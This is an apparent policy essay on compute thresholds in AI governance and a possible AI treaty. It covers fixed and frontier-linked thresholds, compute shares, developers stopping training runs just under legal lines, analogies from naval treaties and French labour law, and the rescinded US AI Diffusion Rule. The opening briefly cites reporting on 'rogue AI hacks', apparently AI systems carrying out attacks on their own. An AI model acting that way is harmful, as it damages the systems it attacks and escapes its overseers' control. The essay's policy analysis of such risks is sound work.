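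*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that California said the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. "Threshold" could refer equally to the compute used to train the models or to the kinds of incident that developers must report. According to a California Assembly analysis (2025), legislators had narrowed some of those kinds to incidents that actually result in harm. If this was the reason, a lower compute threshold would have made no difference.

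The disclosure also led people to reconsider plans for slowing AI development by treaty. On the forum LessWrong, backslashN pointed to a proposal called Plan A, under which developers would publish their algorithmic advances. This was supposed to be safe because inspectors would watch every computing cluster large enough to exploit them. If frontier models need less compute than the planners assumed, smaller, unwatched clusters become dangerous sooner. Another user concluded that a secret project would be easier than the planners thought, so any pause in development could not last as long.

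Vladimir Nesov, who often writes about compute, replied that the exceptions could include Mythos and Fable, Anthropic's strongest models. Nesov supposed that Fable 5.0 had needed 3×10^26 FLOP and that methods had since become about three times as efficient, so a developer would still need about 10^26 FLOP to match it, and more to match its successors. The threshold may therefore still identify the very strongest models, but by this calculation there is no margin left. Another improvement of the same size would let a developer match Fable 5.0 with about 3×10^25 FLOP.

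Earlier outside estimates for these models were higher. *My picture of the present in AI*, an essay on LessWrong, gave about 10^27 FLOP as a reasonable figure for Mythos, assuming a 300-megawatt cluster, equivalent to about 200,000 H100s, running for three months at 40% of peak speed. Anthropic has disclosed nothing that rules this out, but its remark about overestimates gives reason to doubt it.

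Part of the disagreement may come from the unit. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic and about twice as many in 8-bit arithmetic, which is less precise. In the earlier worked estimate, 20,000 H100s needed 84 days for a pretraining run of about 7.2×10^25 operations in 16 bits. In 8 bits, the same chips would perform 1.4×10^26 operations in that time, which would put the run above a 10^26 threshold instead of below it. Nesov had estimated some earlier Claude models at 3×10^26 operations in 8 bits, and now thinks that Anthropic probably trained them in 16 bits. On Nvidia's newest chips, called Rubin, the ratio between the two speeds is 4.4 instead of 2. A threshold stated only in "floating-point operations" would therefore change meaning with each generation of chips, so a treaty would have to name a precision and a way of converting the others.

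The disclosure also makes Epoch AI's conservative forecast of about 10 models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 look more plausible than it did in 2025, since Anthropic is one of the leading developers and most of its 2026 models would not add to that count. But the conservative scenario assumed that investment would level off because AI progress had disappointed investors, whereas Anthropic's runs stayed small in a year of rapid progress. A low count would therefore not have meant that fewer dangerous models existed.

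### Raising and lowering the line

Negotiators can't correct for both larger training runs and better training efficiency by adjusting a single threshold. If the largest runs grow 4.5-fold a year, a threshold of 10^26 FLOP has to rise to about 2×10^27 within two years to keep singling out the same few leaders. If training becomes three times as efficient each year, the threshold has to fall from 10^26 to about 1.1×10^25 over the same period to keep marking the same level of ability. The two adjusted thresholds differ by a factor of about 180.

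A higher threshold keeps the list of states short, which suits a treaty that uses the count to divide costs. But with a threshold of 10^27 FLOP, a state could have developers near the frontier and still have a count of zero if they used efficient methods on modest hardware. The states that spent the most would then carry all the duties, including any duty to test models for abilities that the efficient developers' models also had.

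A lower threshold deals with that problem but makes the other one worse. By mid-2025, four states already had models above 10^25 FLOP. The median forecast is 165 such models by the end of 2028, so the count would cover a whole industry. This would be acceptable for a light duty such as notification, but it would be a poor basis for deciding which governments had special responsibilities. Anthropic's proposal limits the 10^25 threshold to large developers, which reduces the number of companies affected. A treaty that adopted the threshold without that condition would cover many more.

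Somebody also needs the power to move the threshold. The European Commission can amend the EU's threshold without new legislation, and Kumar and Manning point out that the change can go in either direction. California's arrangement is weaker. An earlier version of SB 53 would have let the state's Attorney General adjust its definitions by regulation, but the legislature replaced this power with yearly recommendations to itself, according to the California Assembly's analysis. The first report is due in 2027, and nothing changes unless legislators act on it. The Governor of California (2025) said at the signing that the recommendations would take account of technological developments and international standards. A threshold in an AI treaty would presumably be one of these standards, so a treaty body that was slow to update its number could hold back domestic law as well.

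Treaties are normally harder to amend than either of these laws, since each government usually has to ratify the change. Some treaties avoid this for technical figures. The parties to the Montreal Protocol, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, can tighten its reduction schedules by a vote that binds all of them without new ratification. An AI treaty could do the same for its threshold, but the parties would know which states each proposed number would include. A state whose largest run was 1.5×10^26 FLOP would have a reason to vote for 2×10^26 regardless of the scientific evidence. If the treaty fixed the method of calculation and left only the arithmetic to the treaty body, states would have less room to choose a number that exempts them.

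Another approach is to stop using compute as the measure. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that developers adopt common limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements, and not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Loss reflects better algorithms as well as extra chips, so a developer with efficient methods would reach the limit on a smaller run. Kaplan welcomed the idea but listed drawbacks. Loss measures only the pretrained model, so it leaves out what the model learns during reinforcement learning. Two developers' figures are also comparable only if both test their models on the same text. Such a limit could work between a few laboratories that agree on a test, but would be hard to turn into a number for each state, because a government would depend entirely on its rivals' laboratories to run the test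 honestly.

A government could also drop the threshold for some duties. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), a release from the Governor of California, recommends baseline standards for all AI companies. A treaty that did the same would give every state the same basic duties, which would avoid the erosion of the threshold but would not differentiate between states on those duties.

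### A threshold tied to the largest run

A frontier-connected threshold rises automatically as the largest training run grows. The treaty would fix a fraction, such as one tenth, and count every run that reached that fraction of the largest run so far. With one tenth, M/T in the formula above would always be 10, so the yearly number of models would depend only on S, the largest run's share of the year's training compute, and not on how fast runs grew. If S were 15%, about 15 models a year would count.

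Kumar and Manning's full forecast is consistent with this. From 2025 to 2028 they expect a median of 14 to 16 models a year within a factor of ten of the largest run, with a 90% range of 6 to 35. Epoch AI's median scenario has 11 in 2030. A steady number would let an inspectorate plan its staff years ahead, and negotiators would not have to reopen the treaty whenever someone built a larger cluster.

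A problem with setting the threshold at one tenth of the largest run is that one state's training runs would decide another state's duties. Suppose State P has completed the largest run so far, at 4×10^26 FLOP, and five others of 8×10^25 each, while State Q has a single model of 6×10^25. The threshold is 4×10^25, so all seven runs count. If P's developers then complete a run of 10^27, the threshold rises to 10^26 and Q's model no longer counts.

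| | Threshold | P's count | Q's count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before P's new run | 4×10^25 | 6 | 1 |
| After P's new run | 10^26 | 2 | 0 |

Q now has no duties, although its model has not changed and a criminal or a hostile government could misuse it as easily as the day before. If those duties included security against theft, Q could drop its precautions while the model's parameters were as useful to a thief as ever. P's developers have just trained the largest model in the world, yet P's count has fallen from six to two because its five smaller models dropped out along with Q's. If P's duties grew with its count, P would have reduced them by training a larger model. If the states split a budget in proportion to their counts, P's share would rise from 86% to 100%. Whether P's burden rises or falls therefore depends on how the treaty uses the count.

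Much of this would disappear if the treaty compared each run with the threshold on the day the run finished and then kept it in the count for a fixed period, such as three years. P would have a count of seven after its new run, and Q would still have one. A later run of 6×10^25 FLOP in Q would not count, because a run of that size would by then be further from the frontier. Duties would end on a predictable date rather than whenever somebody else trained a bigger model.

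A second weakness is that the treaty body would have to know the size of the largest run, the number developers most want to keep secret. If the largest run was Mythos and took 10^27 FLOP, as the outside estimate suggested, the threshold would be 10^26. If Mythos actually took 3×10^26 FLOP, the threshold would be 3×10^25. Q's model would count only in the second case. Outside estimates that are too high would therefore release states from their duties by mistake.

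Inspectors would have to look for exaggeration as well as concealment, because a state could lift the threshold above its allies' models by announcing a giant run that never happened or by carrying out a pointless one. At the rental prices and utilisation used earlier, a wasteful run of 10^27 FLOP would cost about $1.9 billion, which few governments would think worthwhile, but a false announcement costs nothing. Nobody gains from overstating a run when the threshold is fixed.

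Finally, a frontier-connected threshold misses efficient models that stay below it, and it widens that gap because it rises with spending while the compute needed for any given ability falls. If Q's developer improved its methods threefold and trained another model with 6×10^25 FLOP, that model would be as capable as one trained with 1.8×10^26 FLOP using the old methods, but it would still be below a threshold of 10^26. A threshold tied to the largest run is therefore a reasonable way to find which countries' developers use the most compute on single models, but a bad way to find every model that could do serious harm. A treaty that needs to do both would have to keep a fixed reporting threshold as well.

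### How shares of compute drift

A threshold set as a share of the world's AI compute doesn't need to be raised as the number of chips grows, because shares always sum to 100%. If a duty began at a share of 5%, at most 20 states could have it at once. With the United States holding about 72%, at most five others could. The number of states with the duty therefore can't grow without limit, as the number of qualifying models does in the forecasts.

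Better training methods don't make the shares misleading either, if the methods reach every state at about the same time. If one state's developers keep a method to themselves, their chips become more productive than everyone else's, and the state's share understates its position.

Shares do drift, however, because they depend on how fast everyone else is buying. After a year, a state's new share is

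s_new = s_old × g_i / g_w

where g_i is the growth of the state's own stock of compute and g_w is the growth of the world's. If a state with 10% doubles its stock while the world's grows 3.3-fold, its share falls to 10% × 2/3.3, or about 6%. A world stock that roughly tripled in 2025 makes such rates realistic. The table continues the case for two more years, starting from 20 million H100-equivalents worldwide. Its last column shows how many training runs of 10^26 FLOP the state could finish in 30 days if it used all its chips at half of peak speed.

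| Year | World stock (millions) | State's stock (millions) | State's share | Runs possible in 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 2 | 10% | 26 |
| 1 | 66 | 4 | 6.1% | 51 |
| 2 | 218 | 8 | 3.7% | 103 |
| 3 | 719 | 16 | 2.2% | 205 |

After three years the state can do eight times as much training, but its share of the world's AI compute has fallen by more than three quarters. This is fine if the share determines how much the state pays toward a common budget, because other states now hold far more of the chips that inspectors have to visit and should pay more. The state would have kept its 10% share, and its old contribution, only if its compute had grown as fast as the world's.

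The same drift is harder to defend for safety duties. Suppose the treaty required every state with at least 5% of the world's compute to host resident inspectors. This state would lose them during the second year, while its capacity to train dangerous models was still doubling annually. A share trigger has the same fault as the threshold tied to the largest run, because other states' purchases can end a state's duty. Negotiators could prevent this by attaching inspections to an absolute number of chips, for example 100,000 H100-equivalents, and using shares only for the budget. More and more states would cross that number as chips became cheaper. The duty to admit inspectors should spread in this way, although the inspectorate's budget would have to grow with the list.

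How often the treaty body updates the shares matters as much as the formula. The United Nations revises its scale of contributions every three years. If the treaty body did the same and the world's stock of compute grew 3.3-fold a year, the stock would become 36 times larger between revisions, and chips in use at one revision would provide less than 3% of the compute at the next. A state that bought chips faster than other states could spend most of the three years paying too little.

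## What happens to duties at the line

Either count gives the treaty body a number for each state, but the treaty still needs a schedule that turns the number into duties, and any cliff effect, where duties jump at a threshold, comes from that schedule. Suppose a duty costs $10 million and starts at 10^26 FLOP. A state whose only large run used 9.9×10^25 FLOP owes nothing, and a state whose only large run used 1.01×10^26 FLOP owes the full amount. A proportional schedule of $1 million per 10^25 FLOP would charge them $9.9 million and $10.1 million.

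Counting training runs above a threshold always creates such a step. A state's share of the world's AI compute changes smoothly with every chip, so a step appears only if negotiators sort the shares into bands.

Lawmakers like duties that begin at a fixed line because they are easy to apply. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes thresholds as a standard way to place heavier obligations on some entities than on others. One of its examples is the US Fair Labor Standards Act, which exempts businesses with less than $500,000 in yearly revenue from its record-keeping rules. Belfield considers the exemption of smaller training runs one of the main advantages of a compute threshold. A developer far below the line does not need an exact figure for its compute, whereas a proportional schedule would require one from every developer.

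Some treaty proposals also set duties in steps. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals, and the four that name thresholds all ban some activity above one. Two of these would regulate training runs from 10^25 FLOP and ban them above 10^27, so the rules would tighten abruptly at two points as runs grew. Another would regulate runs from 10^22 FLOP and hardware from 16 H100s, and ban runs above 10^24 FLOP.

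### Which runs would stop short

A step gives a developer whose plans fall slightly above it a reason to train a smaller model. Since each tenfold increase in compute brings a roughly similar improvement, let a run of C FLOP be worth a × log10(C) to its developer, where a is the dollar value of a tenfold increase. Let F be the cost of the duties that begin at the threshold T. The developer can carry out the run as planned, which is worth

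a × log10(C) − F

or stop just under the threshold, which is worth almost exactly

a × log10(T)

The planned run is better than a run just under T only if a × log10(C/T) is greater than F. So every developer with a plan between T and T × 10^(F/a) does better to stop just under T. If the duties cost a tenth of what a tenfold increase in compute is worth, F/a is 0.1 and the range ends at 1.26T. If F/a is 0.3, it ends at about 2T.

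This calculation ignores the price of chips, which makes stopping short more attractive. A sensible developer plans to add compute until a little more is no longer worth its price. The last part of the planned run is then barely worth what it costs, so the developer loses little by giving it up. With x standing for C/T, stopping short pays whenever

ln(x) − 1 + 1/x < (F/a) × ln(10)

| F/a | Plans that stop short, ignoring the price of chips | Plans that stop short, including it |
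|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | up to 1.02T | up to 1.25T |
| 0.1 | up to 1.26T | up to 2.15T |
| 0.3 | up to 2T | up to 4.3T |

Under these assumptions, even light duties can lead a developer to shrink a training run. At the rental price used earlier, about $190 million for 10^26 FLOP, a developer that planned a run of 1.25×10^26 FLOP would save $47.5 million by cutting it to 10^26. The smaller model would be worth about $53 million less, so the developer would lose only about $5.5 million overall. It would therefore be better off cutting the run if the duties cost more than that.

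The incentive to stop short of the line is probably weaker for the largest companies. A developer racing its rivals may value the last improvement more than the formula assumes. Duties also cost less for a company that already has a model above the line, because it has the safety staff, security and regulatory contacts in place. Developers that would be crossing the line for the first time have the most to gain from stopping short.

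### A state with a single run

Saudi Arabia is on Epoch AI's list of runs above 10^25 FLOP only because of Aramco's model, Metabrain, which has a low-precision estimate of 1.1×10^25 FLOP. If the true figure is 10% lower, or 9.9×10^24, Saudi Arabia is not a frontier state, and its government avoids the roughly $6 million a year it would owe under a split by number of runs.

Removing Inflection-2.5, an equally doubtful American entry, would change almost nothing. Its developer reported using 40% of GPT-4's compute, or 8.4×10^24 FLOP based on Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. The researchers listed the model at 10^25 anyway, because it beat its predecessor on a range of tests and they assumed it had used at least as much compute. Without it, the United States would have 25 runs instead of 26, and its share of the budget would fall from 79% to 78%.

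The incentive to stay just under the line is uneven in the same way. By the formula above, Aramco would have given up less than 5% of the value of a tenfold increase by cutting Metabrain's compute by a tenth. The Saudi state owns most of Aramco and could have told it to make the cut. Washington would gain almost nothing by pressing one of its developers to do the same. A treaty that gave duties to every state with at least one qualifying run would therefore mainly tempt governments with one run or none to stay under the line, and inspectors know least about these governments.

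If the treaty charges the government and the government does not pass the cost on to the developer, the developer has no financial reason to shrink its training run, although the government still has a reason to ask it to.

### Warships built to the limit

In other fields, limits have often led people to aim just below them. The United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy agreed to limit their fleets in the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922. The official British text, the Foreign Office's *Treaty between the British Empire, France, Italy, Japan and the United States* (1924), caps the total tonnage of each country's largest warships, for example at 525,000 tons for the United States and 315,000 for Japan. But it limits smaller warships individually, to 10,000 tons each (Article XI) and guns of at most 8 inches (Article XII). The Naval History and Heritage Command's *Washington Naval Treaty*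 confirms that the treaty did not limit how many cruisers a navy could build.

Navies built up to the treaty limit. By 1931 the world had about seventy "treaty cruisers", all close to 10,000 tons and armed with 8-inch guns, according to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Treaty Cruisers* (1931). The article argued that the First World War had given European navies no reason to want such ships, which were too heavily armed for scouting, too weak for battle, and slower than many of the light cruisers they were supposed to hunt. According to the article, navies wanted them because they were "the biggest and most powerful ships allowed in their class" and because other navies had them. Britain already had a few cruisers of nearly that size before the treaty, but most navies had been building smaller ones with 6-inch guns, so the limit seems to have encouraged larger, more heavily armed cruisers as well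 as restricting them.

A ban on training runs above 10^27 FLOP could have a similar effect. A run just below the limit would be the largest allowed, and governments might fund one for prestige, even if their developers would otherwise have been content with a smaller one.

Japan also used the line in the opposite direction. The treaty allowed it 81,000 tons of aircraft carriers but defined a carrier as a ship of more than 10,000 tons, so smaller ones did not count toward the limit. Japan laid down the Ryūjō in 1929 as a carrier of about 8,000 tons, with a light hull and no armour. During construction the navy doubled the number of aircraft it wanted on board to 48, and the builders had to put a second hangar on top of the first. The ship was so top-heavy that it went back to the shipyard within about a year of entering service. By 1936 the repairs had raised its weight to roughly 10,400 tons,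 above the treaty's line.

The London Naval Treaty of 1930 closed the loophole. Article 3 redefined a carrier as any ship built specifically to carry aircraft, "whatever its displacement" (NavWeaps, *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*). Japan completed no more carriers like the Ryūjō. But Article 8 exempted surface warships of 600 tons or less, and Japan designed a class of heavily armed torpedo boats to stay within that limit. One of them, the Tomozuru, capsized in a storm in 1934.

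### Chips designed for an export rule

Nvidia responded in the same way to American export controls. In October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted sales to China of chips that had both high computing speed and connections to other chips of at least 600 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's A100 met both conditions. Within weeks the company was selling Chinese customers the A800, the same chip with its connections slowed to 400 gigabytes a second, and it later sold them a slowed version of the H100.

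A year later the department replaced the condition about connections with a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in each operation, and set one of its lines at 2,400. Nvidia then designed the H20, which performs 296 trillion 8-bit operations a second and so scores 2,368, about 1% below the line. The rule did not limit memory speed, and Nvidia gave the H20 faster memory than the H100 has, which made the H20 good at running finished models. In April 2025 the government required a licence for the H20 as well.

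Exporters had a lot of money at stake and the rule was precise, so chips quickly clustered just under the limit. The Commerce Department, which could act alone, took about a year to respond to the A800, while the parties to the Washington Naval Treaty took eight years to redefine an aircraft carrier. An AI treaty that needed unanimous agreement to make corrections would probably move at closer to the naval treaty's pace.

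### French firms with 49 employees

The best statistical evidence comes from French labour law, which requires firms with 50 or more employees to set up a works council (a body that represents the staff) and a health and safety committee, send detailed reports to the labour ministry, and meet several other obligations. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) studied French firms from 1995 to 2007 and found a bulge in the number of firms just below 50 employees, followed by a sharp drop. The United States has no such bulge.

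The model by Garicano and colleagues has the same structure as the calculation for training runs. Managers differ in ability, and better managers want larger firms. One manager would earn the same profit by staying at 49 employees as by growing to the best larger size and paying for the regulations. Slightly less able managers stay at 49, and more able ones grow. The researchers estimated that the rules cost firms the same as a 2.3% tax on labour would. Taking into account how rigid French wages are, they estimated the loss at 3.4% of GDP, most of which workers bear through unemployment and lower pay.

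Askenazy, Breda and colleagues (2022), in *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees*, dispute how much of the bulge is real. The usual data on firm size come from tax forms, on which employers report their own headcount. When Askenazy and colleagues recalculated each firm's size from payroll records, using the same definition, the bulge disappeared. The proportion of firms that under-reported their staff rose from about 50% to 70% at the threshold. Employers face heavy fines for errors in payroll records but no tax penalty for a wrong headcount on the tax form. Under-reporting still helps them, because trade unions and employees can usually see only the declared figure. The proportion of firms with a works council rose from about 25% to 60% once the declared size passed 49.

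This matters for a treaty because an AI developer also calculates its own total. Under the European Commission's 30% margin, a developer whose run used 1.29×10^26 FLOP could report 9.95×10^25. That margin covers every planned run that the simple formula predicts developers would shrink when F/a is 0.1, so they could underreport instead. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) warns that unclear accounting rules create such loopholes. It proposes seven principles to make gaming harder without discouraging developers from spending compute on reducing risks. The French case also suggests collecting the number from records that are hard to falsify. For training runs, the nearest equivalent to payroll records is probably a cloud company's bill.

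### Whether AI developers do it

No published study has shown AI developers clustering just below a compute threshold. If developers were avoiding the European line, few models should be just above it, but six of the 33 models on Epoch AI's list are between 1.0×10^25 and 1.2×10^25 FLOP. This isn't strong evidence against clustering, because the list stops in mid-2025, before the European duties applied. It also includes only models at or above the line, so it cannot show whether models cluster below it, and the errors in its compute estimates are larger than the gap that avoidance would leave.

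Too few models are trained near 10^26 to give a clear answer. If developers train about ten models a year in every tenfold range of compute, only one a year would normally fall between 10^26 and 1.26×10^26. If none did, researchers would need a long time to tell whether that was more than chance.

Anthropic disclosed that most of its 2026 models stayed below 10^26 FLOP. Better algorithms explain this well enough, though outsiders would see the same thing if the company were keeping its runs small to escape regulation. That seems unlikely, because it has asked for a threshold ten times lower. The Commission is in the best position to settle the matter, since it could compare the estimates developers make before training with the hours cloud companies billed them for.

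### A line that sorted states

The lines in the Washington treaty and the French labour code applied to ships and firms, while the one in the Montreal Protocol applied to states. Under the Protocol's Article 5, a developing country could delay its reductions by ten years if it consumed less than 0.3 kilograms per person per year of the main ozone-damaging chemicals. It had to meet this test when the Protocol took effect for it, or at any time afterwards until 1 January 1999. Countries that used the delay also had to keep their consumption below the same line. A developing country of 100 million people could therefore qualify at 29,000 tonnes a year but not at 31,000.

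This threshold changes duties as abruptly as any in the AI proposals, but staying just below it did little harm. A government that held its consumption at 0.29 kilograms to keep the delay was using less of the chemicals, as the other parties wanted. A developer that holds a run at 9.9×10^25 FLOP produces a model about as dangerous as one trained with 10^26, but the treaty body loses oversight of it. Negotiators can therefore accept an abrupt change in duties more easily when the measured quantity is itself the harm.

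The Protocol also limited the delay to developing countries, since otherwise a rich country with low consumption could have claimed it. The text does not define "developing country", so the parties had to agree on a list. Measuring consumption per person created a distortion, because a country of a billion people could consume 300,000 tonnes and stay at the limit. A per-person line for AI compute would leave out China, the second-largest holder, long after it had covered much smaller states with a few big data centres. On the delivery figures, the United States has about seven times as much compute as China, but about thirty times as much per person.

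### Shares and the largest holder

If a state pays in proportion to its share of the world's AI compute, there is no line to stop short of. One more chip always costs it a little more. But the extra cost is smallest for the state that already has the most, because its own purchases also enlarge the world total by which the treaty body divides. When a state with share s buys 10% more chips and nobody else buys any, its new share is

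s_new = 1.1 × s / (1 + 0.1 × s)

The table applies this to a world stock of 20 million H100-equivalents and a budget of $200 million.

| Share before | Share after | Chips bought | Extra payment | Extra payment per chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 72% | 73.9% | 1,440,000 | $3.8 million | $2.60 |
| 10% | 10.9% | 200,000 | $1.8 million | $8.90 |
| 1% | 1.1% | 20,000 | $0.2 million | $9.90 |

Each additional chip adds less than a third as much to the largest holder's bill as to the bill of the state with 10%. The largest holder's purchases also cut the other states' bills, since a state that held 10% and bought nothing now has 9.3%. If the treaty also copied the UN's ceiling of 22%, extra chips would add nothing to the largest holder's bill, which would already be at the maximum.

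This hardly matters for a budget, because an advanced AI chip costs tens of thousands of dollars and an extra $9 won't stop anyone from buying one. It would matter if negotiators wanted the schedule to discourage states from building up compute, because the state with the most compute would face the least pressure. A flat fee of $10 per H100-equivalent would raise the same $200 million today and charge every state equally for its next chip. But the inspectorate's income would then grow with the world's stock of compute instead of staying at the level its members had agreed, and treasuries tend to dislike that.

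If duties are assigned by bands of compute share, a small change in a state's share can again change its duties sharply. Suppose a duty begins at 5% of the world's compute and a state has 5.1%, or 1.02 million H100-equivalents. If the treaty counts chips by location, the state can escape the duty by moving 21,000 of them to a data centre across the border. They would need only about 21 megawatts of power there, and the state's companies could still use them over the internet. A rule that counted chips by user would prevent this, but it is much harder to check.

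### Charging only for compute above the line

A treaty could reduce the jump in duties at T by charging a state only for the compute by which each of its runs exceeds T, just as a higher income tax rate applies only to income above the start of the bracket. The table compares how this method and a simple count of runs would divide a $200 million budget, using Epoch AI's list and a threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

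| State | Runs | Bill by number of runs | Compute above the line (FLOP) | Bill by compute above the line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 26 | $157.6 million | 9.35×10^26 | $188.5 million |
| China | 4 | $24.2 million | 4.4×10^25 | $8.9 million |
| France | 2 | $12.1 million | 1.2×10^25 | $2.4 million |
| Saudi Arabia | 1 | $6.1 million | 10^24 | $0.2 million |

Saudi Arabia's bill falls to about $200,000, so a 10% error in the Metabrain estimate no longer matters much. The American figure is too low because eight American models on the list have no published estimate.

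This method has its own disadvantages. Almost half of the compute above the line comes from one model, xAI's Grok-3, so the whole division depends on how well xAI documents that run. Every developer above the line would have to disclose an exact total, whereas a step requires them to report only whether a run crosses the line. If each run has its own allowance, a developer can also avoid the duty by splitting a run of 2×10^25 FLOP into two of 10^25. Giving each state a single allowance for all its runs would prevent that, but the count would then have to include small runs.

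The method also works only for duties that can be divided into amounts, such as payments, and not for duties like notifying the treaty body of a training run.

### Phasing duties in

Negotiators could instead let the duties grow gradually, from nothing at T to their full weight at some higher point U. If they grow evenly with the logarithm of compute, a tenfold increase costs the developer F / log10(U/T) along the way and is worth a. Continuing past T is worthwhile as long as

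U > T × 10^(F/a)

The ramp must therefore be at least as long as the range of plans that a step would have held back. If F/a is 0.3, it has to reach about 2T. When the price of chips is included, some developers will still stop at T, but far fewer. With F/a at 0.1 and a ramp that ends at 10T, only those who planned less than 1.11T would stop there, compared with 2.15T under a step.

A ramp suits inspection days, payments and the number of safety tests. For duties that a state either has or doesn't have, the closest substitute is a series of small steps. Notification might begin at one amount of compute, security requirements at a higher amount and outside testing at a still higher one. If four steps each carried a quarter of the total cost, and F/a for the whole was 0.1, the simple formula gives a held-back range of only 6% above each step. Heim and Koessler also advise higher thresholds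 for stricter requirements, though to keep requirements proportionate rather than to reduce avoidance. Using four steps would also mean the treaty had four thresholds to defend, and to update as the largest runs grew.

### Waiting and averaging

The French legislature tried to soften its thresholds by delaying when duties begin. Until 2019, a firm took on the duties once it had exceeded 50 employees for at least 12 months in the previous three years, and it then had a year to comply. Under a 2019 law known as PACTE, a firm must reach many of the thresholds for five calendar years in a row before the duties apply, and a single year below a threshold ends the duty, according to Option Finance's *Décryptage des mesures sociales de la loi Pacte* (2019). But the labour code still has its own way of counting staff for works councils and union delegates, so one firm can have different official sizes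 for different duties, according to France Stratégie (2025), a government policy institute.

Before the new rule passed, three members of parliament, El Guerrab, Brial and Pancher, argued in *Amendement n° 520* that firms could get around its five-year period by dropping below the line for one year to restart the count. They proposed three years instead, but nobody moved the amendment. Firms could avoid a three-year rule in the same way, though they would have to drop below the line more often.

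For AI, five years would be far too long. If the largest runs grow 4.5-fold a year, a state that first crossed the line in year one could be training models with about 400 times as much compute by year five, when its duties began. The state could also postpone its duties indefinitely by timing its releases so that one calendar year in five had no qualifying run.

Averaging does less damage than waiting because a crossing has some effect at once. If Saudi Arabia completed one qualifying run in three years, its average would be a third of a run a year, and the treaty could charge it accordingly. But an average lags behind when a state's developers are expanding quickly. If a state's runs in three successive years numbered 0, 2 and 10, its average would be 4, less than half its current pace. An average therefore suits budget contributions, where next year's bill can make up the difference, but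 not safety duties, which cannot be delayed.

### Separate lines for entry and exit

The treaty could also set a lower line for ending a state's duties than for starting them. Suppose duties begin when a state has a run of at least 1.3×10^25 FLOP and end only when it has had no run above 10^25 for three years. The entry line would then exceed the European line by 30%, the Commission's margin of error. Metabrain at 1.1×10^25 would not bring Saudi Arabia in, and neither would a modest upward correction. A state that had entered with a run of 1.5×10^25 would not drop out if researchers revised the figure to 1.2×10^25. A treaty that used shares could similarly set entry at 5% and exit at 4%.

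PACTE was slow to impose duties on firms that rose above a threshold and quick to lift them from firms that fell below it, because the legislature wanted to reduce their burden. A safety treaty needs to do the opposite, since a dangerous model stays dangerous after its developer stops training larger ones.

However, slow exit gives states more reason to stay out. If crossing the line commits a state to three years of duties instead of one, F triples. When F/a rises from 0.1 to 0.3, the range of plans that stop short grows from 1.26T to 2T by the simple formula, and from 2.15T to 4.3T with the price of chips included. Slow exit would therefore reduce accidental moves in and out of the duties, but give more states a motive to stay just below the entry line.

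Two states with the same share of compute could also have different duties. If duties began at 5% and ended at 4%, a state that had fallen from 6% to 4.5% would still host inspectors, while a state that had risen from 3% to 4.5% would not. The only reason to give the first government would be that its share had once been higher.

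## Treaty designs that use both counts

A treaty could use the count of frontier training runs to assign duties about a particular model, such as reporting the run or testing the resulting model, and shares of total AI compute to assign duties about hardware, such as registering chips, admitting inspectors and paying for the inspections.

Dividing the duties this way also resolves much of the dispute over attribution, because the developer's home state can take responsibility for the model and the host state for the data centre.

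A safety treaty that uses both counts should apply them separately, because requiring states to meet both thresholds gives any state near one of them a second way to avoid duties. If a treaty put duties only on states with both a run above 10^26 FLOP and at least 5% of the world's compute, neither State A nor State B from the invented example would have any duties, because A has too few chips and B's runs are too small.

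One American export rule and two proposals by researchers have combined limits on training with controls on chips.

### The AI Diffusion Framework

The US Commerce Department came closest to putting such a combination into effect with the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), published in the last week of the Biden administration. It was an export regulation, not an agreement with other governments.

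For models, the bureau set a threshold of 10^26 training operations. Exporters would need a licence to send abroad the weights (the learned parameters) of any model at or above it, unless the developer had published them. The total included fine-tuning but not the collection and curation of training data. The bureau would normally refuse licences for exports outside the United States and 18 listed partners.

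For chips, it sorted countries into three groups and set limits in "total processing performance" (TPP), the measure Nvidia designed its H20 chip around. One H100 has a TPP of 15,840.

| Group | Example | Treatment of advanced AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| The United States and 18 partners | France | No national cap |
| Most other countries | Malaysia | 790,000,000 TPP for 2025 to 2027, or about 50,000 H100s |
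| Countries of concern | China | Licences normally refused |

A government in the middle group could double its allocation by giving Washington security assurances. Data-centre companies there could also apply for approval to hold more. Each approved company had a separate limit in each country, which rose from 633 million TPP in early 2025 to 5,064 million in 2027, or from about 40,000 H100s to 320,000. The bureau chose these figures to stay about twelve months behind the clusters it expected developers to need for the most advanced models. These limits resemble a frontier-connected threshold, but they rise according to a forecast, so regulators don't have to know the size of the largest run. A bad forecast would make every later limit too high or too low.

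The rule also used shares, but of a company's own compute rather than the world's. With the broadest approval, a company from a listed country could place at most 25% of its AI computing power outside the listed countries, and at most 7% in any one country outside them. American companies also had to keep at least half of their computing power in the United States. An American company with 4 million H100-equivalents could therefore have put 280,000 in Malaysia, more than five times Malaysia's own allocation.

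A country within its chip allocation could have trained a model that the rule treated as dangerous, because 50,000 H100s running at half of peak speed would complete a run of 10^26 FLOP, the model threshold, in about 47 days. The bureau expected the frontier to move well beyond that size. It also relied on a separate condition that forbade approved companies to train such models outside the listed countries without permission, according to the copy of the text in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025). The national allocation stayed flat for three years. Fifty thousand H100s were 0.25% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and would be about 0.03% by the end of 2027 if the world's stock kept tripling every year.

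Companies never had to comply with most of the AI diffusion rule, because the Bureau of Industry and Security announced on 13 May 2025, two days before the main deadline, that it was rescinding it. The announcement, *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), cited burdens on companies and damage to relations with dozens of countries that the rule had put in a "second-tier status". *The AI Diffusion Framework*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, had raised the concern that countries in the middle group might drift away from American suppliers and turn to open-weight models, which the rule did not control.

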